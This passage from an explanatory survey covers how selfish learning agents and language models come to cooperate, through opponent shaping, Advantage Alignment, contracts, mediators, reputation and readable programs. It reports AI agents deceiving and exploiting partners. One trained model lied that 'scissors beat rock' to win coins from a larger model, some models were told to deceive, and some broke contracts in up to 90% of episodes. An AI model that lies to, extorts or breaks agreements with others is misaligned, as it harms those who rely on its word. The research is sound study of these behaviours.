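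Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish learner against the agent in Coins. The learner came to cooperate, and both players earned more than two selfish players would. A learner trained against the purely cooperative policy learned to exploit it instead.

This design needs the partner's rewards, both to train the cooperative policy and to calculate the debits. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) replaces those rewards with an estimate. The agent learns to predict how the partner will respond to each of its moves, then estimates the partner's expected reward by applying its own value estimates with the roles swapped. It adds this estimate to its own expected reward to get a cooperative policy, and subtracts it to get a hostile one. The agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed time when the partner's moves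 have harmed it too much.

In a prisoner's dilemma where two cooperators earn 3 each, a standard reinforcement learner earned 3.7 points a round against the purely cooperative version of this agent, which earned 0.7. Once the agent could switch, the pair together earned 5.99 out of a possible 6, compared with 2 for two standard learners. Swapping roles makes sense only if both players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order, though their payoffs can differ in size. Switching helped less in a small version of Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans the river. The main difficulty there is dividing up the work, and threatening to stop cooperating does little to solve it.

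### Learning that anticipates the partner's learning

In the designs above, people wrote the rule for when to punish. Opponent shaping is meant to make reciprocity emerge from learning instead, by having an agent account for how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea with a method called LOLA.

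An ordinary learner changes its policy to raise its payoff on the assumption that the partner's policy stays as it is. A LOLA agent tries to raise the payoff it will get after the partner's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two policies, V₁ and V₂ the expected payoffs, and δ and η the sizes of the two agents' learning steps. Then the LOLA agent changes θ₁ by

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

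Here ∇₁ is the rate of change with respect to the agent's own parameters, and ∇₂ the rate of change with respect to the partner's. The part before the plus sign is ordinary learning. The part after it multiplies ∇₂V₁, which is how much the agent would gain from a change in the partner's policy, by ∇₁∇₂V₂, which is how the agent's policy alters the direction in which the partner learns. This product moves the agent towards policies under which the partner, while learning what is best for itself, also learns what is good for the agent.

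In the caps game, if neither player has any memory, the partner always loses by cooperating more, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore can't influence what the partner learns, so LOLA's extra term is zero and the LOLA agent learns to defect like any other.

Now suppose the agent remembers the partner's last move. It cooperates with probability x if the partner cooperated and with probability y if the partner defected. If the partner cooperates with probability q, its average payoff is

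1 − q + 2[qx + (1 − q)y],

which changes with q at the rate 2(x − y) − 1. The partner therefore learns to cooperate more once x is greater than y by more than one half. Ordinary learning would never lead the agent there. It lowers both x and y, because every act of cooperation costs the agent a point. The LOLA term instead raises x and lowers y, each by 2η(2 − x + y). If x, y and q all start at one half and η is 1, the combined effect is to raise x at a rate of 3.5 and lower y at a rate of 4.5. The agent heads for x = 1 and y = 0, which is tit-for-tat.

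Foerster and colleagues found the same in simulations. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation pays −1 and mutual defection −2, two LOLA agents behaved consistently with tit-for-tat 81% of the time and received an average payoff of −1.06. Two ordinary learners did so 21% of the time and averaged −1.98. The researchers also paired the two kinds of learner with each other, with the following payoffs for the first agent.

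| First agent | Partner is an ordinary learner | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A machine gets a higher payoff with LOLA against either partner. So if Bill and Rose each had to pick one of these learning rules for their machines, both would pick LOLA out of self-interest, and both would be better off.

However, LOLA assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) reports that LOLA agents act as if they could shape the partner without adapting in return. A LOLA agent also needs to know the partner's parameters or estimate them from its behaviour. In a version of Coins, when two agents knew each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. When they had to estimate the parameters, the figure was about 60%, not far above the 50% expected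 if they ignored colour.

The main obstacle to using LOLA with large models is the amount of computation it requires. The quantity ∇₁∇₂V₂ has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models. For two models with 7 billion parameters each, ∇₁∇₂V₂ would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

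### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to shape a partner's behaviour with much less computation. They assume that the partner maximises its own reward and is more likely to choose actions that are worth more to it. An agent can then get the partner to repeat helpful moves just by treating it well after them and badly after harmful ones.

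Many reinforcement learning methods use the *advantage* of a move, which is how much better things turned out than the agent could expect on average from that situation. Training makes moves with positive advantages more likely and moves with negative advantages less likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at time t, A₁(t), with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

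- A₁(t) is what ordinary training uses.
- A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, which is positive if the current moves help the partner.
- The bracket adds up the agent's own earlier advantages, with recent ones counting most. It is positive if things have been going well for the agent.
- β sets the strength of the added part, and γ is the discount factor.

The added part favours moves that help the partner when the agent's recent results have been good, and moves that hurt the partner when those results have been bad.

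To see how this produces reciprocity, suppose both players of the caps game have chosen at random so far, earning 1.5 points a round on average. Cooperating now puts the agent 0.5 points below its average and the partner 1 point above its own. With β = 2 and γ = 0.9, and counting only immediate payoffs and one earlier round, the formula gives cooperating the following weights.

| Last round | Agent's advantage in that round | Weight on cooperating now |
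|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Only the partner defected | −1.5 | −2.93 |
| Only the agent defected | 1.5 | 1.93 |
| Both defected | −0.5 | −1.31 |

Without the added part, the weight would be −0.5 in every row and the agent would learn to defect. With it, the agent learns to cooperate after its partner cooperates and to defect after its partner defects, which is tit-for-tat again. Duque and colleagues got policies very close to tit-for-tat when they trained agents this way on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They also proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term can be written as a similar product of advantages. Their own formula only changes a number in the ordinary update, so it doesn't require a table of parameter pairs.

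### Language models that learn to split coins

Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment to language models and tested it on three games of ten rounds each.

The simplest game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The prompts called the two choices A and B and never named the game, so that models could not just repeat what they had read about it.

In an item-splitting game, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 points to an agent, and both agents can see all the values. They ask for quantities at the same time, and if they ask for more than there is, the game divides the items in proportion to the requests. The pair earns the most when each agent leaves the other the items that the other values more.

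The coin game adds conversation and private information. Each agent gets a hand of rock, paper or scissors that the other can't see. The agent with the winning hand values each of the ten coins at 10 points, and the other agent values them at 1. They exchange messages, request coins, and then learn each other's hands and requests before the next round. If both are honest and the winner takes all the coins, they average 50 points each per round. If the agent with the losing hand also asks for all ten coins, it gets five of them, so it gains 5 points and its partner loses 50.

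The researchers first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train several open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, against copies of themselves. Every family ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models earned more than greedy players would at first, but their earnings then drifted down. In the coin game, they learned to report their hands honestly and then ask for everything.

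Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards learned to cooperate, and averaged 49.9 points with each other in the coin game. But when they were paired with greedy agents, the cooperators got 17.5 and the greedy agents got 50.6. The cooperators' score in that pairing was lower than what greedy agents got when playing each other.

Advantage Alignment gave better results. The table shows average points per round for Qwen-2.5-7B. The researchers hand-coded the greedy and cooperative players for the item game and trained them for the coin game.

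| Pairing | Item game | Coin game |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator with greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |

The agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with each other and lost little to greedy partners. They also took advantage of partners that never retaliated, so they were not purely reciprocal.

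In these results, owners face a different choice than they do with caring machines. In the coin game, if the partner's machine is greedy, an owner does slightly better with a greedy machine (27.5 against 26.2). If the partner's machine has trained with Advantage Alignment, the owner does much better with the same training (41.6 against 30.0). The choice is therefore a stag hunt. If every machine is one of these two kinds, Advantage Alignment is the better choice as soon as about one partner in ten uses it, and in the item game about one in fifty is enough.

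A greedy learner might still find a weakness that a fixed greedy opponent would not. To check this, Piche and colleagues trained new Qwen models to maximize their own reward against opponents that no longer learned. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps in the coin game, the small model began to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock. The larger model accepted the claim and asked for fewer coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had the same result. Against an Advantage Alignment agent, a learner instead learned to cooperate, because no other strategy earned more reward. Both OpenAI models date from 2025 and used little reasoning, so newer models might not be fooled this way.

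Prompting was not a good substitute for training. An untrained model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma but cooperated less reliably in the other two games.

The method also needed two other changes. In half the training games, the agent faced an earlier version of itself. Without this, training on the item game produced greedy agents. In the coin game, learning stalled unless the researchers compared each game's result with the results of other games that had the same random hands. With both changes but β set to zero, every run turned greedy, so the added term was essential.

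Even the full method was unreliable. In each of the two splitting games, 2 of the 8 training runs ended up greedy. The averages in the table include these failures. If the two failed runs in the coin game earned the greedy score of 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. The method also failed on Olmo3 7B, a model from a second family, which produced garbled output in all three runs after roughly 400 training steps. Piche and colleagues had kept the settings they chose for Qwen, so better settings might fix this, but so far the cooperative results come from one family of models.

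### From extortion to cooperation

An agent that can shape what its partner learns doesn't have to aim for a fair outcome. In the caps example for LOLA, the partner learned to cooperate whenever x exceeded y by more than one half, so the agent doesn't need to return every act of cooperation. Suppose it cooperates 60% of the time after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects. A partner that always cooperates then averages 1.2 points, more than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection, while the agent averages 2.4.

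This is an extortion strategy of a kind that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. Whatever the partner does, the agent's gain over mutual defection is seven times the partner's. The partner could refuse the deal by defecting, which would leave both players with 1 point each, but a learner that follows its own reward will accept it.

An agent that learns during play can also exploit its partner more than it could with a fixed strategy. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to serve as an agent's learning rule, which updates the agent's policy after each match. During play, the rule uses only the agent's own experience. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an ordinary learner, the learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and the agent in only 16.4%. The agent first had to lead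 the learner into cooperating. When it played its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds.

Two agents with this learning rule cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds. But when the rule trained against itself, Lee and colleagues scored each agent by the pair's average reward rather than by its own reward. The result is therefore weaker evidence that selfish agents can learn to cooperate than it looks.

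But extortion can lead to cooperation without such help. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that agents that take account of their partners' learning extort ordinary learners but come to cooperate with each other. Ordinary learners had to be present in training, because a group without them kept defecting against each other. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) then showed that the same agents can be both the extorters and the learners being extorted.

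The researchers trained small neural networks on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, using the caps payoffs with 1 point subtracted from each. Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy had randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes. The agents trained only on their own rewards and did not know which kind of opponent they were facing. They learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods the researchers tried.

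To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out during a game what its opponent was doing and to switch to the best reply.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. Because the frozen agent adapted to whatever it met, the new one could steer it into cooperating on unfair terms, and learned to extort it.
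3. They let two of these extorters train against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, first within a game and then, as training continued, in its lasting policy.

The earlier arithmetic may explain why the last stage works. When an agent faces an extorter that returns 60% of its cooperation, it gives up 1 point for each extra act of cooperation and gets back 1.2 on average. This is true of both agents, so their own rewards lead them to cooperate more.

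Mutual defection returned in one experiment when the researchers told each agent at the start of a game whom it was facing, and in another when they removed the fixed strategies so that the agents met only each other. In both cases, the agents no longer needed to work out during play how their opponent behaved. When an agent does not adapt during a game, its partner cannot influence its behavior, so nothing pushes the agents away from defection.

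The third stage was less reliable with one of the two training methods, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Extorters trained this way moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting.

Language models also adapt during a conversation, and Weis and colleagues think that training them with varied partners could make them cooperate too. The models that turned greedy in Piche and colleagues' experiments had played only against copies of themselves, much like the agents without fixed opponents. But neither team trained a language model with varied partners. Adapting is not enough by itself, since the language models studied by Liu and colleagues cooperated less when they could see more of the past.

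### Larger groups and private rewards

Nearly all of these results come from two-player games, where retaliation hurts only the player who cheated. The Advantage Alignment formula extends easily to more players. In the version in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), the agent adds up the advantages of all the other players, but it cannot tell from the sum which of them to reward.

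The best evidence from a larger group is a test by Duque and colleagues in Commons Harvest, the game in which apples stop growing back if players strip a patch bare. Five copies of an Advantage Alignment agent played with two agents trained to exploit others. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a trained exploiter scores 1, the copies scored 1.63 each and kept more of the apple patches alive. None of the other methods scored above 0.94. Following the rules of an earlier contest, the researchers reported the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The test also doesn't show whether the agents punished the exploiters or just harvested with more restraint.

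Advantage Alignment also uses the partner's advantages, which depend on the partner's rewards. A developer that trains copies of one model against each other knows those rewards, but a company whose agent negotiates with a competitor's agent does not. The trained policy runs without them, so the company could train its agent in simulation and then deploy it. How well this works depends on how similar the real partner's rewards are to the simulated partner's. The methods of Morri, Lee and Weis and their colleagues don't need the partner's rewards during play, but they have succeeded mostly in small games. In a version of Coins, the learning rule found by Lee and colleagues was almost the same as ordinary reinforcement learning, and it lost to two older shaping methods.

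Lee and colleagues also had trouble reproducing some of this work. They wanted to enter Advantage Alignment and its predecessor, *LOQA* (2024), in their tournament, but left both out because their own versions did not match the published results closely enough.

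## Which rules and agreements make cooperation pay for a selfish machine?

Designers can also leave a machine selfish and change the game so that cooperating earns it more than defecting. Its owner then has no reason to swap it for a greedier one. Mu, Guo and colleagues (2024) survey both approaches in *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond*, separating external motivations, such as payments and contracts, from motives like fairness that designers build into an agent's own reward.

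In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require a cooperation mechanism to leave players free to act as they would have in the original game and to add no payoffs of its own, which rules out outside subsidies. The mechanism must also make cooperation a rational choice. Talking before the game fails this last requirement because defection is still the dominant strategy.

### Contracts

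Suppose Bill and Rose sign a contract under which whoever keeps their cap gives the other 1.5 points. If both keep their caps, the transfers cancel out.

| | Bill cooperates | Bill defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rose cooperates** | Rose 2, Bill 2 | Rose 1.5, Bill 1.5 |
| **Rose defects** | Rose 1.5, Bill 1.5 | Rose 1, Bill 1 |

If Bill gives up his cap, Rose now gets 2 by giving up hers and 1.5 by keeping it. If he keeps his, she gets 1.5 by giving hers up and 1 by keeping it, so cooperation is now the dominant strategy. Any payment above 1 would work, since it only has to exceed both greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). Selfish players will sign, because they expect 2 each with the contract and 1 each without it. Once they have signed, both cooperate, so the payment is never made.

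The example is adapted from Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), *Get It in Writing*, with 3 points added to every payoff. They also proved a general result for games with many steps. One agent proposes a contract that lists the payments between agents for every situation and combination of actions, and can include a signing fee. If any other agent vetoes it, they all play the original game. If the agents can observe everything and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible collective welfare. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, which rules out threats that a player would not carry out.

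The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. The others accept a contract only if they get at least what they would have had without one, and the proposer keeps the rest, so the proposer wants the total to be as large as possible. In the caps game the largest total is 4, and Rose would get 1 without a contract. Bill can therefore offer her the contract above with a signing fee of 1 point, which leaves him with 3 and her with 1. Cooperation doubles the total, but Rose is no better off. Designers could cap the payments to make the split fairer, though this might reduce welfare. If several agents can make proposals, some equilibria fall short of the best total.

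Christoffersen and colleagues trained selfish agents in groups of two, four and eight on five games. The researchers set the form of each contract, and the agents chose only the amount. In Cleanup, an agent received up to 0.2 points from the others for each piece of waste it removed from the river. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with few other apples around it gave the rest of the group up to 10 points.

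In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts brought groups of every size to the best possible total. Ordinary reinforcement learning did poorly in Cleanup with four or eight agents, probably because the proposer had to choose a contract before the others had learned how to respond to one. The researchers then had the agents learn to play under randomly drawn contracts before learning which contracts to propose and accept. In the three games with many steps, this two-stage training nearly always did at least as well as a single controller trained to maximise the group's total. The exception was Harvest with two agents, who have so many apples that they hardly face a dilemma.

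### Payments and fines without a contract

In the same experiments, some agents could give each other part of their reward at any time without signing anything. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, they ended up defecting, much like agents that could not transfer reward. Once Bill has given up his cap, giving him points would lower Rose's total and could not change what he did. If they won't meet again, a selfish Rose therefore gives him nothing, and Bill can work this out in advance.

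Binding promises are more useful, but if the players make them separately, each has an incentive to promise less than the other. Suppose Bill has already promised Rose 1.5 points for giving up her cap. She needs to promise him only slightly more than 1 point to make giving up his own cap his best reply. Both then cooperate, but Rose ends up with almost 2.5 points and Bill with just over 1.5. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that separate promises do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A contract avoids this problem because it fixes both amounts together and takes effect only if both players accept.

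Fines have a similar weakness. The agent who imposes a fine gives up some of its own reward, while the whole group shares the benefit, so fining is itself a public good and selfish agents will free ride on it. In Harvest, the agents that fined overharvesters and so protected the apples did this because Hughes and colleagues had added envy to their rewards.

A central authority can take over the fining. *Escaping the State of Nature* (Long, 2019), an undergraduate thesis, borrowed this remedy from Thomas Hobbes. Q-learning agents voted by majority to create a "Sovereign", which then changed their rewards so that defecting no longer benefited them. These agents were significantly better than ordinary Q-learners at finding the long-term cooperative strategy. But Long had also modified them to take account of each other's learning, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the Sovereign.

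In most of this work, people decide which actions earn a payment or a fine. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) write in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that finding a general method for learning both these conditions and the size of the payments and fines is an open problem.

### Delegating to a mediator

Ivanov and colleagues studied a mechanism that needs no payments. A mediator is a trusted third party that makes the move for any player who delegates to it, following a rule that everybody knows in advance. In the caps game, the mediator could give up both caps if both players delegate, and keep the delegator's cap if only one does. Rose's payoffs are then:

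| Rose's choice | Bill delegates | Bill gives up his cap himself | Bill keeps his cap himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Give up her cap herself | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Keep her cap herself | 1 | 3 | 1 |

For Rose, delegating is never worse than keeping her cap, because the mediator gives up her cap only if it also controls Bill's. Delegating is better if Bill delegates too. But if Rose is certain that Bill will keep his cap, she gets 1 whether she delegates or not, so both players keeping their caps is still an equilibrium.

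Ivanov and colleagues trained two selfish agents on a prisoner's dilemma, together with a mediator that acted for any agent that delegated to it. The mediator learned to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated. Without the mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. With it, each agent delegated about 96% of the time, and when both did, the mediator cooperated for each of them 98% of the time.

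In larger groups, a player has a reason not to delegate to a mediator. In a public goods game with three players, one token each and a multiplier of 2, each player gains 1 token if all three delegate and the mediator contributes their tokens. If only two delegate and the mediator still contributes, those two gain a third of a token each and the third player gains four thirds, so the third player does better by not delegating.

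The mediator can remove this temptation by contributing for a pair only three quarters of the time. The outsider's expected gain then drops to 1, the same as from joining. Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator with two constraints. One penalised it for letting outsiders gain more than they would by joining, and the other protected those who joined. With three agents, the mediator learned to contribute for a pair 77% of the time, close to the theoretical 75%, and the group's score rose from 65% of the maximum to 89%. The constraints made a larger difference in bigger groups, raising the score from under 1% to 83% with ten agents and from 1% to 82% with twenty-five.

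Making delegation last longer also helped. In a repeated version with three agents, the group scored 48% of the maximum when agents could withdraw after every step, and 99% when delegating bound them for ten steps.

### Repetition and reputation

A platform can turn a single meeting into a repeated one by matching the same agents again and not telling them which round will be the last. In the caps game, the threat of retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half.

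If partners change every round, the victim of a defection may never meet the defector again, so later partners have to respond instead. They can do so only if they see the defector's record, and this will deter the defector only if more rounds are likely.

A record of moves alone doesn't show why a player defected. Suppose Rose sees that Bill defected in his last game. He may have exploited a cooperator, or he may have been refusing to cooperate with a known cheat. If Rose punishes him either way, nobody can safely punish cheats. Tewolde and colleagues describe a rule that avoids this. Everyone starts "good", and a player becomes "bad" by defecting against a good partner. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. To apply the rule, Rose has to know whom Bill was playing, whom that partner had played before, and so on. There is evidence that people mostly use simpler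 rules and judge others by what they did last.

### Programs that read each other's code

The owner of a program can back a promise to cooperate by publishing the code and handing it to a platform that will run exactly that code, whereas people can't prove that they mean what they promise. Bill and Rose then each choose a program instead of a move, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs from which no owner gains by submitting a different one.

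One of Tennenholtz's examples, now known as CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If Bill and Rose both submit it, they get 2 each. If Rose submits anything else, CliqueBot keeps Bill's cap and she gets at most 1. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though they play only once and exchange no payments. But CliqueBot is brittle, because one extra space in Rose's copy makes both programs defect.

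A better program would respond to what the other program does, however its code is written. The main difficulty is that if each program starts by running the other to see what it will do, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither finishes.

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that look for a proof instead. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to a certain length for one that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if not, so no program can exploit it. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough. This may be surprising, because each copy seems to need a proof of its own cooperation before it can cooperate.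 They cooperate because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. The two copies meet this condition, because a short enough proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate.

Letting programs read each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. Companies are unlikely to show competitors all their code, so Duclaux and colleagues gave programs only partial information about each other in a prisoner's dilemma. The more information the programs had, the more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and the more of it survived when successful programs spread.

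Searching for proofs about large programs is seldom practical. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models to read the code instead, though only approximately. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when comments and class names were removed, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. That was good for 2025, but a model that misjudges one program in six can still lose a lot to a partner who writes misleading code.

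In a second experiment, copies of the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each program played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or of Coins, and the models then read each other's code and wrote new programs, for ten versions in all. Some models were told to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The models told not to deceive or exploit lost points to the other two kinds, though only moderately.

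The programs made the most use of the opponent's code in the first version and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves and don't need to read its code. Ordinary reciprocity was possible because the game lasted ten rounds, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether language models could reach CliqueBot's kind of cooperation in a game played once. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection among the three kinds, honest and deceptive populations were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma, while pure score-maximisers took over in Coins.

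### Six language models under four mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts on the same games and models. They first proved that if every player prefers an outcome to a particular Nash equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual defection, each mechanism has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with that outcome's payoffs. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough, and reputation also needs complete records.

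The proof uses versions of the grim trigger, in which everybody returns to the original equilibrium if anyone departs from a plan for the better outcome. With a contract, each player who follows the plan collects a large payment from every other player, and the payments cancel out if everyone follows the plan.

The theorem does not rule out bad equilibria. If everyone else defects whatever happens and rejects every contract, a player gains nothing by cooperating or accepting one. Christoffersen and colleagues get a stronger result for contracts because they let a single agent make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, but this arrangement also lets that agent keep the whole gain.

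The experiment used four games:

- the prisoner's dilemma, with the caps payoffs;
- a public goods game with three players and a multiplier of 1.5;
- the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and if the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2;
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money while the other decides whether to share the returns.

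The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. The prompts left out the names of the games and instructed each model to maximise its own points, so the results show how models play when told to be selfish.

Under repetition and reputation, the chance of another round was 80%, and models saw the last three rounds. Under the other two mechanisms, each model first proposed a mediator or a contract, and the group then voted for one. In the table below, 0% is the payoff when everybody defects and 100% is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which models with above-average scores became more common in the population.

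| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's own games only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
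| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, and selection removed what cooperation there was. Contracts did best on average, but most of their lead over mediation came from the public goods game. In the trust game, repetition did best.

The figures after selection are encouraging, but they were calculated from the original scores, and no model learned anything new. The averages rose because models that handled a mechanism badly dropped out. Under mediation, for instance, GPT-4o scored only 24% in the mixed population and often failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator. So the mechanisms reward models that use them well, which is what a selfish owner would look for in a mechanism.

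Reputation did much worse than the theorem allows. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Geminis defected in at least half of its first rounds, before anyone had a record. Models then cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They did even worse when they could also see the games of a partner's earlier partners, although the theory needs this information. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked better with shorter records, which fits the memory curse that Liu and colleagues describe. It also worked better when another round was less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

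The models were fairly good at writing rules. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other players did. The group needed only one sound proposal, since voting usually selected one that everybody approved.

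The models did not gain equally from contracts. On a scale where 100% is what a model would earn if everybody cooperated, Gemini without reasoning averaged 114% and Claude averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

### Who enforces the rules, and who monitors?

Each mechanism needs someone to observe what the players do and someone to act on it.

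| Mechanism | What someone must observe | Who enforces it | Needs payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The partner's earlier moves | The partner, by retaliating | No |
| Reputation | Everyone's earlier moves, and against whom | Later partners | No |
| Contract | Who broke the terms | Whoever can take points or money from the players | Yes |
| Mediator | Who has delegated | The mediator, which makes the moves itself | No |
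| Readable programs | The code that will actually run | The platform that runs it | No |

In earlier experiments on contracts, software enforced the terms perfectly, so an agent that defected could not avoid the penalty. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tested contracts without enforcement. Two language models negotiated a catering contract and then carried it out over several weeks of payments and deliveries, with uncertain prices and spoiled stock. Models broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes, and still broke them when the terms were easy to meet. Telling the models not to defect, or describing institutional incentives against it, cut this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the models then earned significantly less. An owner can therefore gain by leaving such prompts out, just as an owner can gain by not making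 a machine care about others.

Contracts in plain language also need an interpreter. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models crossed a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the right colour for each move. Neither player started with any chips of the other's main colour, so one or both might need the other's help to get across. In one version, the players' agreement was turned into code that transferred the chips automatically, and a player without the chips it owed scored zero. In another, a separate language model acted as judge, rereading the whole negotiation before each move and deciding whether the agreement covered it. A third version shared out points at the end. Self-negotiated contracts could improve on what the models achieved by trading alone. In the plain-language version, though, a judge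 that misreads the agreement will enforce it wrongly, and the players cannot appeal.

Complicated procedures can also discourage agents from cooperating. In a simulated market, *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) found that contracting collapsed because it took several stages, while agents could delegate to a mediator in one step and without a fee. They made 8,330 trades under mediation and 2,717 under contracts. Mediation also did better than sanctions and courts, which act only after someone has defected.

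The same market showed a limit to monitoring. Honest agents could check claims about past trades in a public ledger, but no record could disprove the rumours that hostile agents spread about intentions, such as a claim that a trader was sending its best deals elsewhere. Mediated trades between honest agents were still worthwhile, because the mediator guaranteed that both sides would deliver.

Contracts of this kind require payments, which are not always possible. Bill may be so attached to his cap that no number of points would make up for losing it, or two companies' programs may have no common account. A mediator, a shared history or readable code can still help, but the theorem for those mechanisms covers only outcomes that every player prefers. It does not cover one of the games that Christoffersen and colleagues used, in which an ambulance is stuck behind a line of cars approaching a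 merge. The ambulance loses 100 points for every moment of delay, while each car loses only 1. The group does best if the cars let the ambulance through, but the cars lose by waiting. The ambulance can pay them to wait under a contract, but without payments, a selfish driver who never expects to need an ambulance has no reason to delegate to a mediator that would pull over.

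## How do groups of language-model agents behave when they share a resource or a task?

Contracts and mediators help only where somebody has set them up. When agents share a computing budget, a code repository or a calendar without either, the outcome depends on how the models behave by default.

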